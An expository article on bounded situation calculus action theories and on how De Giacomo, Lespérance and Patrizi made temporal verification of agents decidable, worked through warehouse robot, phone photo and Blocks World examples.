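# Bounded action theories in the situation calculus: how De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi made agent verification decidable

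## Describing an agent in logic, and why infinitely many objects are a problem

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change a world. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to describe what an agent, such as a robot or a program, can do and what effects its actions have. John McCarthy introduced the language in 1963, and most current work uses the version Ray Reiter set out in 1991. The language is so general that many natural questions about an agent's future, such as whether it will ever reach a certain condition, have no algorithm that always halts with the right answer. Automatic methods for such questions mostly assumed a finite number of states, which excludes a robot that handles new parcels for as long as it runs. Giuseppe De Giacomo, Yves Lespérance and Fabio Patrizi proved that an algorithm does exist for a large class of descriptions, provided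 that only a bounded number of facts hold at any one time. The agent may still run forever and meet infinitely many objects. The result appeared in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories and Decidable Verification* (2012) and, in a more general form, in *Bounded situation calculus action theories* (2016).

### A warehouse robot in axioms

In a small example from the 2016 article, a robot works in a warehouse with a shipping dock and k storage locations, SL1 to SLk. There are three types of action: arrive(x), in which item x arrives at the dock; move(x, l, l′), in which the robot carries x from location l to location l′; and ship(x), in which x leaves from the dock. The relation At(x, l, s) holds when item x is at location l in situation s. At is a fluent, meaning a relation whose truth can change from situation to situation.

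The last argument, s, is a situation. In McCarthy's original version, a situation was a complete state of the world at an instant. Reiter instead defined it as the sequence of actions performed since the start. He wrote in the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997), "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history". The constant S0 is the initial situation, before any action, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. So do(ship(Box1), do(arrive(Box1), S0)) is the history in which Box1 arrived and was then shipped. This situation is different from S0, even though the warehouse is equally empty in both.

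Each action type has one precondition axiom, which gives the conditions under which an action of that type is possible. Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s. In the formulas, ≡ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ∃ means "there is".

Poss(move(x, l, l′), s) ≡ IsLoc(l′) ∧ ¬∃z.At(z, l′, s) ∧ At(x, l, s)

Poss(arrive(x), s) ≡ ¬IsLoc(x) ∧ ¬∃l.At(x, l, s) ∧ ¬∃z.At(z, ShipDock, s)

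Poss(ship(x), s) ≡ At(x, ShipDock, s)

The robot can move x from l to l′ exactly when x is at l and l′ is a location with nothing in it. An item can arrive when it is not a location, the dock is empty and the item is not already somewhere in the warehouse. It can leave when it is at the dock. The condition ¬IsLoc(x) in the second axiom is not in the published version. The logic treats both items and locations as objects, so without this condition the storage location SL1, or even the dock, could arrive at the dock as an item. Omitting it does not affect the theorems, but it allows histories that make no sense for a warehouse.

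Effects are harder to describe than preconditions. One could write an axiom that Box2 is at the dock after arrive(Box2), but it would not imply that Box1, which was in SL1, is still there, as any person would assume. This is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Axioms for what an action changes do not determine what stays the same. Adding a separate axiom for each thing that stays the same works, but the number of axioms grows with the number of action-fluent pairs. A theory with 50 action types and 100 fluents could need close to 5,000 of them, and a modeller who forgets one gets wrong or missing conclusions.

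Reiter's solution was to write one axiom per fluent, which covers every way in which that fluent can change. He called it a successor state axiom. For the warehouse it has this form:

At(x, l, do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺ ∨ (At(x, l, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻)

Here γ⁺ abbreviates the conditions under which action a puts x at l, and γ⁻ the conditions under which a takes x away from l. Item x is at l after the action if the action put it there, or if it was there before and the action did not remove it. The two abbreviations stand for:

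γ⁺ = (l = ShipDock ∧ a = arrive(x)) ∨ (IsLoc(l) ∧ ¬∃z.At(z, l, s) ∧ ∃l′.(At(x, l′, s) ∧ a = move(x, l′, l)))

γ⁻ = (At(x, ShipDock, s) ∧ a = ship(x)) ∨ ∃l′.(IsLoc(l′) ∧ l′ ≠ l ∧ ¬∃z.At(z, l′, s) ∧ a = move(x, l, l′))

Suppose Box1 is in SL1 and the next action is arrive(Box2). This action neither moves nor ships Box1, so γ⁻ is false for Box1 and SL1, and the axiom implies that Box1 is still in SL1. No separate axiom is needed for boxes that stay put.

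The part of γ⁺ for arrivals does not repeat the precondition that the dock must be empty, so the successor state axiom alone would put two boxes at the dock after two arrivals in a row. The precondition axiom makes the second arrival impossible. This is why the results concern only executable situations, those reached by actions that were possible when performed.

The initial facts complete the description. In S0, no object is at any location, and the only locations are ShipDock, SL1, …, SLk. (IsLoc never changes, so one can treat it as a fluent that no action affects.) Reiter called the combination of precondition axioms, successor state axioms, initial facts and some housekeeping axioms a basic action theory. The housekeeping axioms ensure, among other things, that different names stand for different objects and that situations are finite sequences of actions. De Giacomo and colleagues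 assume finitely many action types and fluents but infinitely many names for objects, so another box could always arrive.

The right-hand side of each axiom mentions only the current situation s and the fluents that hold in it, which will be important later. The robot's possible actions and their effects therefore depend only on the present facts, regardless of how the warehouse reached that state.

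### One given future, and all possible ones

To find out whether Box1 will be in SL1 after it arrives and the robot moves it there, we replace the statement about the final situation with the right-hand side of the successor state axiom, which refers only to the situation one action earlier. We repeat this until the statement refers only to S0. This technique, called regression, turns a question about the outcome of a given action sequence into a question about the initial facts.

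Regression needs the action sequence in advance. A warehouse owner is more likely to ask whether two items can ever end up in the same location, or whether the robot can always empty the building, whatever has happened so far. "Always" and "eventually" range over all executable situations. Even a single box can arrive and leave any number of times, so there are infinitely many of these situations and regression cannot check them all.

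The standard method for answering such questions about a finite system is to represent it as a transition system, which is a graph of states and the steps between them. Each state is labelled with the facts that hold there. Two histories that end in the same facts can share one state, because the axioms refer only to present facts and the possible futures are therefore the same. A warehouse with one storage location and one box has three states, in which the box is outside, at the dock or in storage. The box can move in either direction between outside and the dock, and between the dock and storage.

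Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a transition system satisfies a temporal property. To find out whether the robot can always still empty this small warehouse, the algorithm first marks the state in which the box is outside. It then repeatedly marks every state from which one step leads to a marked state. The first round adds the dock, the second adds storage, and the third adds nothing. Every state is now marked, so the answer is yes. The algorithm must halt because the number of states is finite and every round except the last marks at least one more. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that any action theory with a given finite set of objects reduces to ordinary model checking.

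Merging histories in this way removes the infinity that comes from long runs, but not the one that comes from infinitely many objects. With two storage locations and 10 possible boxes, the warehouse has 1,021 states, counting every way of placing distinct boxes in three places. With 100 possible boxes it has 1,000,201. With an endless supply it has infinitely many, and the algorithm could not even finish listing the states one step from the empty warehouse, because each box that might arrive gives a different next state. Capping the supply at 100 boxes would make the system finite, but without further argument, a correct answer for that system leaves open what happens with more boxes. The main part of the decidability proof supplies that argument for bounded theories.

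De Giacomo and colleagues observed in 2012 that business processes are hard to analyze for the same reason as robots. Good tools existed for checking the flow of a process and for handling data separately, but a process that keeps taking in new data has infinitely many states, which classical model checking cannot handle.

No algorithm can decide "eventually" questions for every action theory. Reiter and others have used the situation calculus to describe Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so such an algorithm could also decide whether any program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. To make verification decidable, we have to restrict the theories or the questions.

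### What was decidable before, and what the two papers added

Earlier researchers had restricted the language itself. In *Automata Theory for Reasoning About Actions* (1999), Ternovskaia proved that a fragment of the language is decidable. The fragment allows statements about finite and infinite sets of situations, so it covers questions about unending behaviour. Her decision procedure uses automata that read infinite trees, which suit a world that branches with every choice of action. However, fluents in this fragment take no object arguments. It can include a fluent for "the dock is occupied", but not At(x, l, s), which would apply to any box that arrives.

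Gu and Soutchanski (2007), in *Decidable Reasoning in a Modified Situation Calculus*, allowed objects but limited the variables. Their axioms may use only two object variables, x and y, along with quantifiers such as "at least three", and no action may have more than two arguments. The relation At would fit these limits, but the action move(x, l, l′) would not unless the starting location were dropped. Logicians already knew that satisfiability is decidable in this two-variable logic, and Gu and Soutchanski modified regression so that it never introduces a third variable. Their procedure works even when the initial facts are incomplete. It can determine whether a statement holds after a given sequence of actions and whether the agent can carry out a given sequence at all, but it cannot check whether a statement always holds or eventually holds. Other methods did check such temporal properties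 over infinite state spaces, but they relied on approximations and could fail to give an answer.

De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi kept the language almost unchanged and limited how many facts can hold at once. In 2011 Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi had used a bound on the size of states to decide properties of data-centred business processes, written in a temporal logic called CTL. De Giacomo and colleagues brought the idea to the situation calculus at the 2012 conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning (KR), where they defined bounded action theories and proved the first decidability theorem for them. The theorem covers properties written in a version of the µ-calculus, a temporal logic that can express everything CTL can and more. They proved it first for a completely known initial situation and then for one in which only some of the starting facts are known.

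The 2012 theorem had two limitations. It assumed standard names, meaning that every object has its own name in the language and nothing exists besides the named objects. Its temporal logic also could not follow an object from one situation to another. The logic could express that the robot can always still empty the warehouse, which mentions no particular item, but it could not directly express that each item now in the warehouse can itself eventually leave. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi suggested a partial remedy, adding fluents that act as registers and store an object for later reference.

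De Giacomo and colleagues removed both limitations in a longer article, which *Artificial Intelligence* received in June 2015 and published online in May 2016. Objects no longer need names, and formulas in the new logic, µL_p, can refer to the same object across situations for as long as some fluent still holds of it. They also showed that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. They gave a procedure for testing whether a theory whose initial situation is within a given bound stays within it in every executable situation.

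## When an action theory is bounded, and how to make or test one

A fluent such as At(x, l, s) holds of tuples, here pairs of an item and a location. De Giacomo and colleagues call a fluent bounded by b in a situation if it holds there of fewer than b distinct tuples. A basic action theory is bounded by b if its axioms imply that every fluent is bounded by b in every executable situation, however long its history. The limit applies to each fluent separately, so a theory with five fluents and b = 10 allows at most 45 facts to hold at once. The active domain of a situation consists of the objects that occur in some fluent there and the constants that the theory names. Each fact mentions a fixed number of objects, so the bound also limits the size of the active domain.

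First-order logic can express such a bound without arithmetic. "At least three" means that the fluent holds for three distinct tuples, and "fewer than three" is the negation of that. The bound is therefore a first-order statement about one situation, so regression can convert it into a statement about the situation one action earlier.

In the warehouse, IsLoc always holds of the same k + 1 locations, the dock and the k storage locations. At holds of at most one item per location, because the preconditions rule out arrivals at an occupied dock and moves to an occupied location. So neither fluent holds of more than k + 1 tuples. De Giacomo and colleagues describe this theory as "bounded by k+1", but their definition of "bounded by b" requires fewer than b tuples per fluent, so the smallest bound is k + 2. The slip does not affect the theorems, which need only some fixed bound.

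Every theory with a finite domain is bounded, since n objects form only n² pairs, but a bounded theory can also have an infinite domain. Suppose Box1 arrives and leaves, then Box2, then Box3, and so on forever. This run involves infinitely many objects, yet At never holds of more than one pair at a time. *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (2012) draws the same distinction for business processes that obtain data from outside. A run-bounded process encounters a limited number of values in a whole run, so a run-bounded warehouse would eventually have to stop accepting new boxes. A state-bounded process has a limit only on the number of values present in any one state.

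In 2011, *Verification of Deployed Artifact Systems via Data Abstraction*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi, put a bound on the states of business processes. It justified the bound by arguing that any machine running such a process has finite memory, so its database can hold only a limited number of values at a time. De Giacomo and colleagues credited them with the idea and looked for ways to obtain a bound from the axioms of a theory.

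### Blocking actions that would exceed the bound

One way to make any basic action theory bounded is to add to every precondition axiom the condition that the resulting situation would be within the bound b. One step of regression turns this condition into a statement about the present situation, as a precondition axiom requires. The new theory is bounded by b if the initial situation is, because every permitted action leads from one bounded situation to another.

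De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with photos on a phone:

PhotoStored(p, do(a, s)) ≡ a = takePhoto(p) ∨ (PhotoStored(p, s) ∧ a ≠ deletePhoto(p))

If taking a photo is always possible, the number of stored photos can grow without limit. Suppose we block with b = 101, so that the phone holds at most 100 photos, and write n for the number of photos it holds in s. The precondition becomes:

Poss(takePhoto(p), s) ≡ (¬PhotoStored(p, s) ∧ n < 100) ∨ (PhotoStored(p, s) ∧ n < 101)

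Adding a new photo requires a free place, so the phone can hold at most 99 photos beforehand. Taking a photo that is already there adds nothing, so it is possible even when the phone is full. The 2012 paper left out this second case and so ruled out a harmless action. The 2016 article corrected the omission.

Blocking can make an action permanently impossible. A full phone can take a new photo once its owner deletes an old one, but in a theory without a delete action it could never take another. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore advise modellers to include actions that remove tuples. They also call the example far from realistic, since real photos differ in size, but note that a more accurate model of the phone's memory would be bounded too.

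### Adding no more than each action removes

Some theories need no extra condition to stay bounded. A theory is effect bounded if, for every fluent, each possible action removes at least as many tuples as it newly adds. The number of tuples in each fluent then never rises, so a theory that starts within a bound stays within it.

Whether a theory is effect bounded can depend on the choice of fluents. In the Blocks World, a standard toy example, a robot stacks blocks on a table. Suppose one fluent, OnTable(x, s), represents blocks on the table and another, On(x, y, s), represents blocks on other blocks. Moving B1 from the top of B2 to the table then adds a tuple to OnTable and removes none from it. The action also removes a tuple from On, but the condition applies to each fluent separately, so the theory is not effect bounded.

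Treating the table as an object solves the problem. The only fluent is now On(x, y, s), where y is a block or the table, and the only action is move(x, y), which is possible only if x is already on something other than y. Each move therefore removes one pair from On and adds one, so the number of pairs stays the same. A new block can't be moved in, because it is not yet on anything. To let new blocks in, De Giacomo and colleagues add an action replace(x, y), which removes block x and puts a new block y in its place. The robot can then handle infinitely many blocks over time, while the number present stays constant.

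The formula for this condition in the 2016 article is too weak. It compares the number of tuples an action makes true with the number it makes false, but the second number includes tuples that were already false. By this count, moving B1 onto B2 deletes the pair (B1, y) for every y other than B2, which is infinitely many pairs. A theory in which the robot can keep putting new blocks on the table forever would therefore satisfy the formula. In an abridged version of the 2012 paper, De Giacomo and colleagues give a better formula, which counts an added tuple only if it was false before and a deleted tuple only if it was true before. This formula should cover only possible actions, because otherwise an impossible move of a block from outside would violate it.

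No algorithm can decide in general whether a theory is effect bounded, although it is often easy to see in a particular case. A theory can also be bounded without being effect bounded. In the warehouse, arrive(x) adds a pair to At and removes none, but At stays bounded because the action's precondition requires the dock to be empty.

### Letting facts fade

Under the successor state axioms considered so far, a fact stays true until some action makes it false. In a fading fluents theory, a fact lapses after a set number of actions unless something renews it. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a robot that records where objects are. The action moveTo(o, l) or observe(o, l) adds the pair (o, l) to the record. The action takeAway(o), in which someone else takes object o to an unknown place, removes o from the record.

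To make the record fade, the modeller replaces At with several fluents that represent its age. With a fading length of 3 there are four of them, At₃, At₂, At₁ and At₀, and the robot has a record of an object's location if any of the four holds. With γ⁺ and γ⁻ again for the conditions under which action a adds or removes the pair, the first two axioms are:

At₃(o, l, do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺ ∧ (a adds fewer than b pairs)

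At₂(o, l, do(a, s)) ≡ At₃(o, l, s) ∧ ¬γ⁺ ∧ ¬γ⁻

The axioms for At₁ and At₀ follow the pattern of the second axiom. When the robot observes Box1 in SL1, the pair (Box1, SL1) enters At₃. After three unrelated actions the pair is in At₀, and a fourth removes it from the record. If the robot observes Box1 again before then, the pair returns to At₃.

If the initial situation is bounded by b, so is the whole theory. Each action adds fewer than b pairs to At₃, and every other fluent contains only pairs that were in the next younger fluent one action earlier. Here each action adds at most one pair, so b = 2 is enough, and the robot has a record of at most four objects at a time.

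The condition in brackets must count only the pairs that the performed action adds. The formula in the 2016 article counts every pair that any action could add. Because the robot could observe infinitely many objects, that count would be infinite, so the condition would always fail and nothing would enter the record. The article's example of a cleaning robot uses the right count, with one room for each cleaning action, and the proof also works with this count.

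A fading theory of this kind describes what the robot remembers. Box1 may still be in SL1 long after that fact has faded from the robot's memory, so a property proved of At₃ to At₀ may not hold of the warehouse.

### Testing a theory against a given bound

A modeller may also want to know whether an existing theory is bounded by some b. A situation is critical if some action possible in it would break the bound. If the initial situation is within the bound, the theory stays within it if and only if no executable situation is critical. Regression turns "this situation is critical" into a first-order statement about the present facts. The modeller then has to check that this statement is always false, which is a temporal property of the kind that the verification procedure in the next section can check. However, that procedure works only for bounded theories, so using it here seems to assume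 the answer.

De Giacomo and colleagues avoid this circularity by checking a modified theory in which no action is possible in a critical situation. The modified theory never exceeds the bound, so the procedure can determine whether it reaches a critical situation. It also matches the original theory up to and including the first critical situation on any path. If the modified theory can reach a critical situation, the original can reach it too and then break the bound with one more action. If the modified theory cannot reach one, both theories allow the same actions in every reachable situation, so the original is also bounded by b.

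For example, we can test whether the original phone theory, without blocking, is bounded by 101. The modified theory allows photos until the phone holds 100. The original theory would then allow a 101st, so it is not bounded by 101.

Whether an action theory is bounded by a given b is decidable, but whether it is bounded when b is unknown is undecidable, according to *Verification of Generic, Relational Transition Systems* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022). One can test larger and larger values of b, but if the theory is unbounded, the search never ends. In *State-Boundedness in Data-Aware Dynamic Systems*, Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2014) proved that the question is undecidable even for very simple database systems, in which every relation takes a single object. The difficulty comes from actions that can empty a whole relation at once. For simple systems without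 such actions, the question is decidable, though answering it still takes a great deal of computation. The paper also gives conditions that guarantee a bound, which a program can check from the description of the actions. Roughly, the program looks for a loop that keeps producing new values and passes them to a loop that keeps old ones. If there is no such pattern, the system is bounded, but a system that has one may be bounded too.

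The test also assumes that the initial situation is within the bound, and no algorithm can check this for every first-order description. For any description D and any fluent F that does not occur in it, the statement "either D is true and F holds of something, or every fluent is empty" guarantees that every fluent is empty exactly when D contradicts itself. An algorithm for checking initial bounds could therefore decide whether any first-order description contradicts itself, which is known to be impossible. When the initial situation is a finite list of facts, one can check the bound by counting them.

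### Do real domains stay bounded?

De Giacomo and colleagues give several reasons to expect bounds in practice. Almost every fact about the world eventually stops being true, and agents forget facts that they never use or can no longer confirm. Many relations also have a natural limit, such as the number of passengers on a plane or cars in a parking lot. Others, such as the guests at a wedding, clearly have a limit even though it is hard to specify.

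An action theory can be unbounded even if every fact eventually stops holding. Suppose one box arrives each day, and the nth box stays for n days. Every box leaves, but after 100 days about 50 are present, and the number keeps growing. For decay to guarantee a bound, there must be a common limit on how long facts last and a limit on how many can begin at once. Fading fluents impose both limits.

As Belardinelli and colleagues argued, finite memory guarantees a bound. It also limits the length of the names a machine can store, so the machine has only finitely many states and ordinary model checking applies to it in principle. But if the bound is the number of records that fit on a server, the check would be far too large to run. The argument from capacity seems most useful to me because it can give a small bound. The warehouse's bound, for example, depends on its k + 1 locations and stays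 the same however many different boxes arrive.

A theory is unbounded if it keeps a record that grows without limit. Adding a fluent Shipped(x, s) to the warehouse, true of every box that has ever left, would have this effect. An owner might well want such a fluent, for instance to check that no box is shipped twice. The order-processing example of Belardinelli and colleagues is also unbounded as designed, and becomes bounded only when they limit the size of its database.

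Some computations need unlimited storage by definition. De Giacomo and colleagues mention pushdown automata, simple machines with a stack of unlimited height. To check whether brackets match at any depth of nesting, such a machine must keep track of all the brackets still open. Turing machines, which have an unlimited tape, are another example. Calvanese and colleagues report that verification is undecidable even for much simpler systems, which have two lists and actions that add an object to a list, remove one or test whether a list is empty. An everyday system with two growing queues could do all of this.

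A modeller can always impose a bound by blocking, but blocking changes the system. Every sequence of actions that is possible in the blocked theory is also possible in the original, with the same facts at each step, so the original can reach any condition that the blocked theory can, including an error. A proof that something never happens in the blocked theory may not hold for the original, which also allows sequences that blocking rules out. Belardinelli and colleagues show that results about mixed properties, such as "it is always possible to empty the database", do not in general carry over either, whether the property holds or fails in the blocked theory. All these results carry over if the real system has the same limit. A proof about the blocked phone applies to a real phone that refuses the 101st photo, but not to one that makes room by deleting the oldest.

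## Stating temporal properties and reducing them to a finite check

Checking a bounded theory requires a precise language for statements about the future and a finite transition system on which an algorithm can test them. De Giacomo and colleagues state properties in µL_p, a first-order version of the µ-calculus. They prove that every bounded theory with a fully known initial situation has an abstraction, a finite transition system that satisfies exactly the same µL_p formulas as the infinite original.

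### What the robot can reach, and what always holds

µL_p has two operators for single steps. ⟨−⟩Φ is true in a situation if Φ is true after some possible action, and [−]Φ is true if Φ is true after every possible action. Let Empty abbreviate ¬∃x∃l.At(x, l), which is true when no item is in the warehouse. Then Empty ∨ ⟨−⟩Empty ∨ ⟨−⟩⟨−⟩Empty is true if the robot can empty the warehouse in at most two actions. "The robot can eventually empty the warehouse" sets no limit on the number of actions, so in this style it would need an infinitely long formula. A least fixpoint expresses it in one line:

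µZ.(Empty ∨ ⟨−⟩Z)

Z stands for a set of situations. It must contain every situation in which the warehouse is empty and every situation from which some action leads into Z. The formula is true in exactly the situations in the smallest such set. The word "smallest" is necessary because the set of all situations also meets both conditions.

Call this formula CanEmpty. A greatest fixpoint expresses that it always holds:

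νZ.(CanEmpty ∧ [−]Z)

This formula is true in the members of the largest set Z such that CanEmpty holds in every member and no possible action leads outside Z. The smallest such set is empty. µL_p allows Z only under an even number of negations, which guarantees that these smallest and largest sets exist.

Both formulas are true in the initial situation of the warehouse, but they concern what the robot can do. The formula µZ.(Empty ∨ [−]Z) means instead that the warehouse will become empty whatever actions occur. It is false whenever a box is at the dock, because the robot could carry that box to storage and back forever.

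The step operators do not distinguish one action from another. If a property depends on which action occurred, the modeller can add a fluent such as LastShip(x, s), which holds of x exactly when the last action was ship(x). This fluent holds of at most one object in any situation, so the theory stays bounded.

### Following one object through time

To express that each item can itself leave, a µL_p formula follows the item with the condition LIVE(x), which is true when x is in the active domain. With ∀ for "for every" and → for "if … then", the property is:

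∀x.(∃l.At(x, l) → µY.(¬∃l.At(x, l) ∨ (LIVE(x) ∧ ⟨−⟩Y)))

µL_p can express the property that, for every item now in the warehouse, either the item has left, or it is still live and some action leads closer to its departure. A step operator in µL_p may apply to a formula about x only together with LIVE(x). Quantifiers may range over all objects inside a description of a single situation.

The modeller must also decide what happens if x disappears too early. In that case, LIVE(x) ∧ ⟨−⟩Y is false and LIVE(x) → ⟨−⟩Y is true. The conjunction means that the item can remain until it leaves the warehouse, and the implication means that it can leave if it remains.

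µL_p cannot express "A shipped item can come back." Once Box1 has left, no fluent holds of it, so LIVE(Box1) is false and the formula can no longer refer to it (assuming that the axioms do not name Box1). De Giacomo and colleagues argue that this loses little. The theory no longer has any facts that distinguish Box1 from the other boxes outside, so if any of them can arrive, Box1 can too, and the property is trivially true. "Box1 will come back, whatever actions occur" is trivially false, because other boxes could keep arriving instead forever.

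A modeller who cares about a particular box can keep it live with a register, a fluent Reg(x, s) that holds of at most one object. The action setReg(x) stores x and is possible only when the register is empty, and clearReg empties it. Adding a fixed number of registers keeps the theory bounded.

### Why finitely many states are enough

As in the finite warehouse, what can happen next depends only on the present facts, and a µL_p formula does not mention situations explicitly. Its truth in a situation therefore depends only on the fluents that hold there. Where a formula or axiom refers to "some action", a finite list of action types with object parameters can replace that reference.

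The infinite domain is the next obstacle. Consider the statement that something can arrive:

∃x.(¬IsLoc(x) ∧ ¬∃l.At(x, l)) ∧ ¬∃z.At(z, ShipDock)

An algorithm cannot test every object, but objects outside the active domain are all alike because no fluent holds of any of them. For such an x, IsLoc(x) and At(x, l) are false, so the first part of the statement is true. Objects in the active domain are locations or items already in the warehouse, and none of them can arrive. The whole statement therefore reduces to whether the dock is empty. A classical theorem shows that, over an infinite domain, every first-order formula of the kind used here can be rewritten so that its quantifiers range only over the active domain, which is finite in a bounded theory.

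By the same reasoning, every new object must enter as a parameter of an action. Suppose an action made At hold of an object that was neither in the active domain beforehand nor a parameter of the action. Nothing in the axioms would distinguish this object from infinitely many others outside the active domain, so At would hold of all of those too and break the bound.

The remaining step is to merge situations that differ only in the names of objects. "Box1 is at the dock" and "Box7 is at the dock" describe the same pattern, and what the robot can do next is the same up to renaming. The constants ShipDock and SL1, which the axioms mention, must keep their names. But merging every pair of states with the same pattern can make a false formula true. Suppose a warehouse has two storage locations, with Box1 in SL2 and Box2 at the dock, and the robot moves Box2 to SL1. Swapping the boxes' names in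 the result gives a state with Box1 in SL1 and Box2 in SL2. If the transition led to that state instead, Box1 would appear to have moved to SL1 while the robot was carrying Box2. The merged system would then satisfy the formula "after one action, the item now in SL2 can be in SL1 with the dock empty", which is false in the warehouse.

De Giacomo and colleagues rule out such errors with a relation they call persistence-preserving bisimulation. It pairs states of two transition systems and matches the live objects in each pair one to one. The facts in the two states must be the same under this matching. Every step from either state must have a corresponding step from the other, and the resulting states must also be paired. Objects that survive the step must keep their partners, and an object that enters must not take the partner of one that has just left. The matching can then drop the departed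 objects.

Two systems related in this way satisfy the same µL_p formulas. For formulas without fixpoints, the proof is by induction on their structure. It depends on LIVE, which ensures that whenever a formula refers to the same object before and after a step, that object has a counterpart in the other system. Formulas with fixpoints reduce to this case because one can unfold each fixpoint into an infinitely long formula. For example, CanEmpty is equivalent to "empty now, or after one action, or after two", and so on.

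### Building the finite abstraction

The remaining step is to construct a finite system that has this relation to the infinite one. The procedure starts from the initial state and explores one state at a time. Let N be the largest number of parameters that any action takes. For each state, the procedure chooses N names that are not live there, reusing names from other states where possible. It then tries every action with these names and the live ones as parameters, and computes the resulting facts from the successor state axioms. N additional names are enough because one action can introduce at most N new objects, and all objects that are not live are interchangeable.

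If an existing state has the same facts up to renaming, the procedure draws a transition to it. The renaming must leave every object that was live before the action unchanged, which prevents the swap of Box1 and Box2 described above. If no existing state matches under such a renaming, the procedure adds a new one. It stops when no unexplored state remains.

For a warehouse with one storage location, where only objects that are not locations can arrive, the result has four states and six transitions.

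| State | At the dock | In SL1 | Possible actions and the states they lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | nothing | nothing | arrive(Box1) → Dock |
| Dock | Box1 | nothing | ship(Box1) → Empty; move(Box1, ShipDock, SL1) → Storage |
| Storage | nothing | Box1 | move(Box1, SL1, ShipDock) → Dock; arrive(Box2) → Full |
| Full | Box2 | Box1 | ship(Box2) → Storage |

Two names, Box1 and Box2, are enough for an endless supply of boxes because they can be reused. When Box2 leaves the full warehouse, the next box to arrive is called Box2, whichever box it is. When the warehouse is empty, the next box to arrive is called Box1. This reuse doesn't affect the truth of any µL_p formula, because these formulas cannot refer to a box after it has left.

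To check whether the robot can always empty the warehouse, the algorithm marks the state Empty, then adds Dock, Storage and Full in successive rounds. All four states satisfy CanEmpty, so CanEmpty always holds in this small system and therefore in the infinite one.

The owner may also want to know whether the robot can clear any occupied location in one step. In the states Dock and Storage, it can do so by shipping or moving the only box. In Full, it can ship Box2 from the dock, but it has no free location to move Box1 to. Since the robot can reach Full, the property does not always hold.

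The robot can clear any location within two steps. From Full, it ships Box2 and then moves Box1 to the dock, which leaves SL1 empty. The formula De Giacomo and colleagues give for this property is too strong, because it requires the location to be clear after exactly two steps. With one storage location, every action either fills or empties the dock, so an occupied dock is always occupied again two steps later, and the formula is false. It also fails in larger warehouses when they are full, because the robot can only ship the item at the dock, and any action after that puts another item there. Adding "or after one step" to the formula corrects it.

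The general proof needs a limit on the number of names the procedure can use. If the theory is bounded by b, each fluent contributes at most b times its number of object arguments to the active domain. The sum of these products and the number of constants in the axioms gives a limit b′ on the live objects in one state. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the procedure never uses more than 2b′ + N names across all its states. A limited number of names allows only finitely many different states, so the procedure must halt.

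In the small warehouse, b is 3. The fluent At has two object arguments, IsLoc has one, and there are two constants, so b′ = 3·2 + 3·1 + 2 = 11. The action move has three parameters, so N = 3 and the limit is 25 names. The abstraction uses only four, for two locations and two boxes. The estimate is high partly because it counts every entry in every fluent as a different object.

The procedure reuses old names where it can, which reduces the upper limit on the number of names to b′ + N, here 14. It introduces a fresh name only if fewer than N used names lie outside the current state. The N names it chooses then include all of those, so together with the current state's live objects, of which there are at most b′, they cover every name used so far.

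### What happens if objects need not persist

The abstraction depends on the theory but not on the property, so a user can build it once and check any number of µL_p formulas on it. The LIVE conditions make this possible.

Suppose a shelf holds one object, and each action replaces it with a different one. The procedure produces two states, with Box1 on the shelf in one and Box2 in the other, and the system alternates between them. Without the requirement of persistence, a formula could express that three different objects are on the shelf in turn:

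∃x₁.(LIVE(x₁) ∧ ⟨−⟩∃x₂.(LIVE(x₂) ∧ x₂ ≠ x₁ ∧ ⟨−⟩∃x₃.(LIVE(x₃) ∧ x₃ ≠ x₁ ∧ x₃ ≠ x₂)))

This is true of the real shelf but false in the abstraction, where the third object is Box1 again. µL_p excludes the formula because it compares x₁ with x₃ even though x₁ has left the shelf by the second step. Adding names to the abstraction does not solve the problem, because any abstraction with n objects gives the wrong answer for a formula of the same form about n + 1 different objects.

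The abstraction can instead depend on the formula. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013) took this approach in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* for bounded business processes involving several agents. They used a first-order version of CTL, which has fixed operators such as "on some path, eventually" instead of general fixpoints, and added operators for what agents know. Quantified objects need not persist, so the finite abstraction must be large enough for the number of variables in the formula.

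*First-order μ-calculus over generic transition systems and applications to the situation calculus* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach from CTL to the full first-order µ-calculus, without LIVE conditions, and proved that verification remains decidable for bounded action theories. If each state has at most b live objects, an abstraction with 2b objects plus one for each variable in the formula suffices, provided it also has enough objects for the variables in the axioms. For the formula about three objects on a shelf, this comes to five objects, and an abstraction of that size gives the correct answer.

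Their result applies to transition systems they call generic, in which whatever can happen in one state can also happen, with the names changed accordingly, in any state that differs only in names. Every action theory in the situation calculus produces such a system. Calvanese and colleagues found that dropping persistence adds less expressive power for these systems than one might expect. If two generic systems each have infinitely many objects in total but finitely many live in each state, and an unrestricted formula is true in one and false in the other, then so is some µL_p formula. The shelf example does not contradict this, because its two-state abstraction is not generic: it allows Box2, but not Box3, to replace Box1.

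Bounding the theory is not enough to make verification decidable for properties of single runs. A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single infinite run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. Calvanese and colleagues proved that verification of first-order LTL is undecidable even when each state contains only one object. In their construction, each action records one object and a label from a finite list, and any combination may follow any other. An LTL formula can then express, for example, that the first object never appears again with label a. Logicians already knew that no algorithm can decide whether all infinite sequences of this kind satisfy a given formula.

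The first-order µ-calculus is decidable on bounded systems and first-order LTL is not, so the first-order µ-calculus cannot express everything that first-order LTL can. Without quantification over objects, the µ-calculus can express everything that LTL can, and researchers had assumed that this carried over to the first-order versions. *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* had relied on that assumption to conclude that the µ-calculus becomes undecidable when live objects need not persist.

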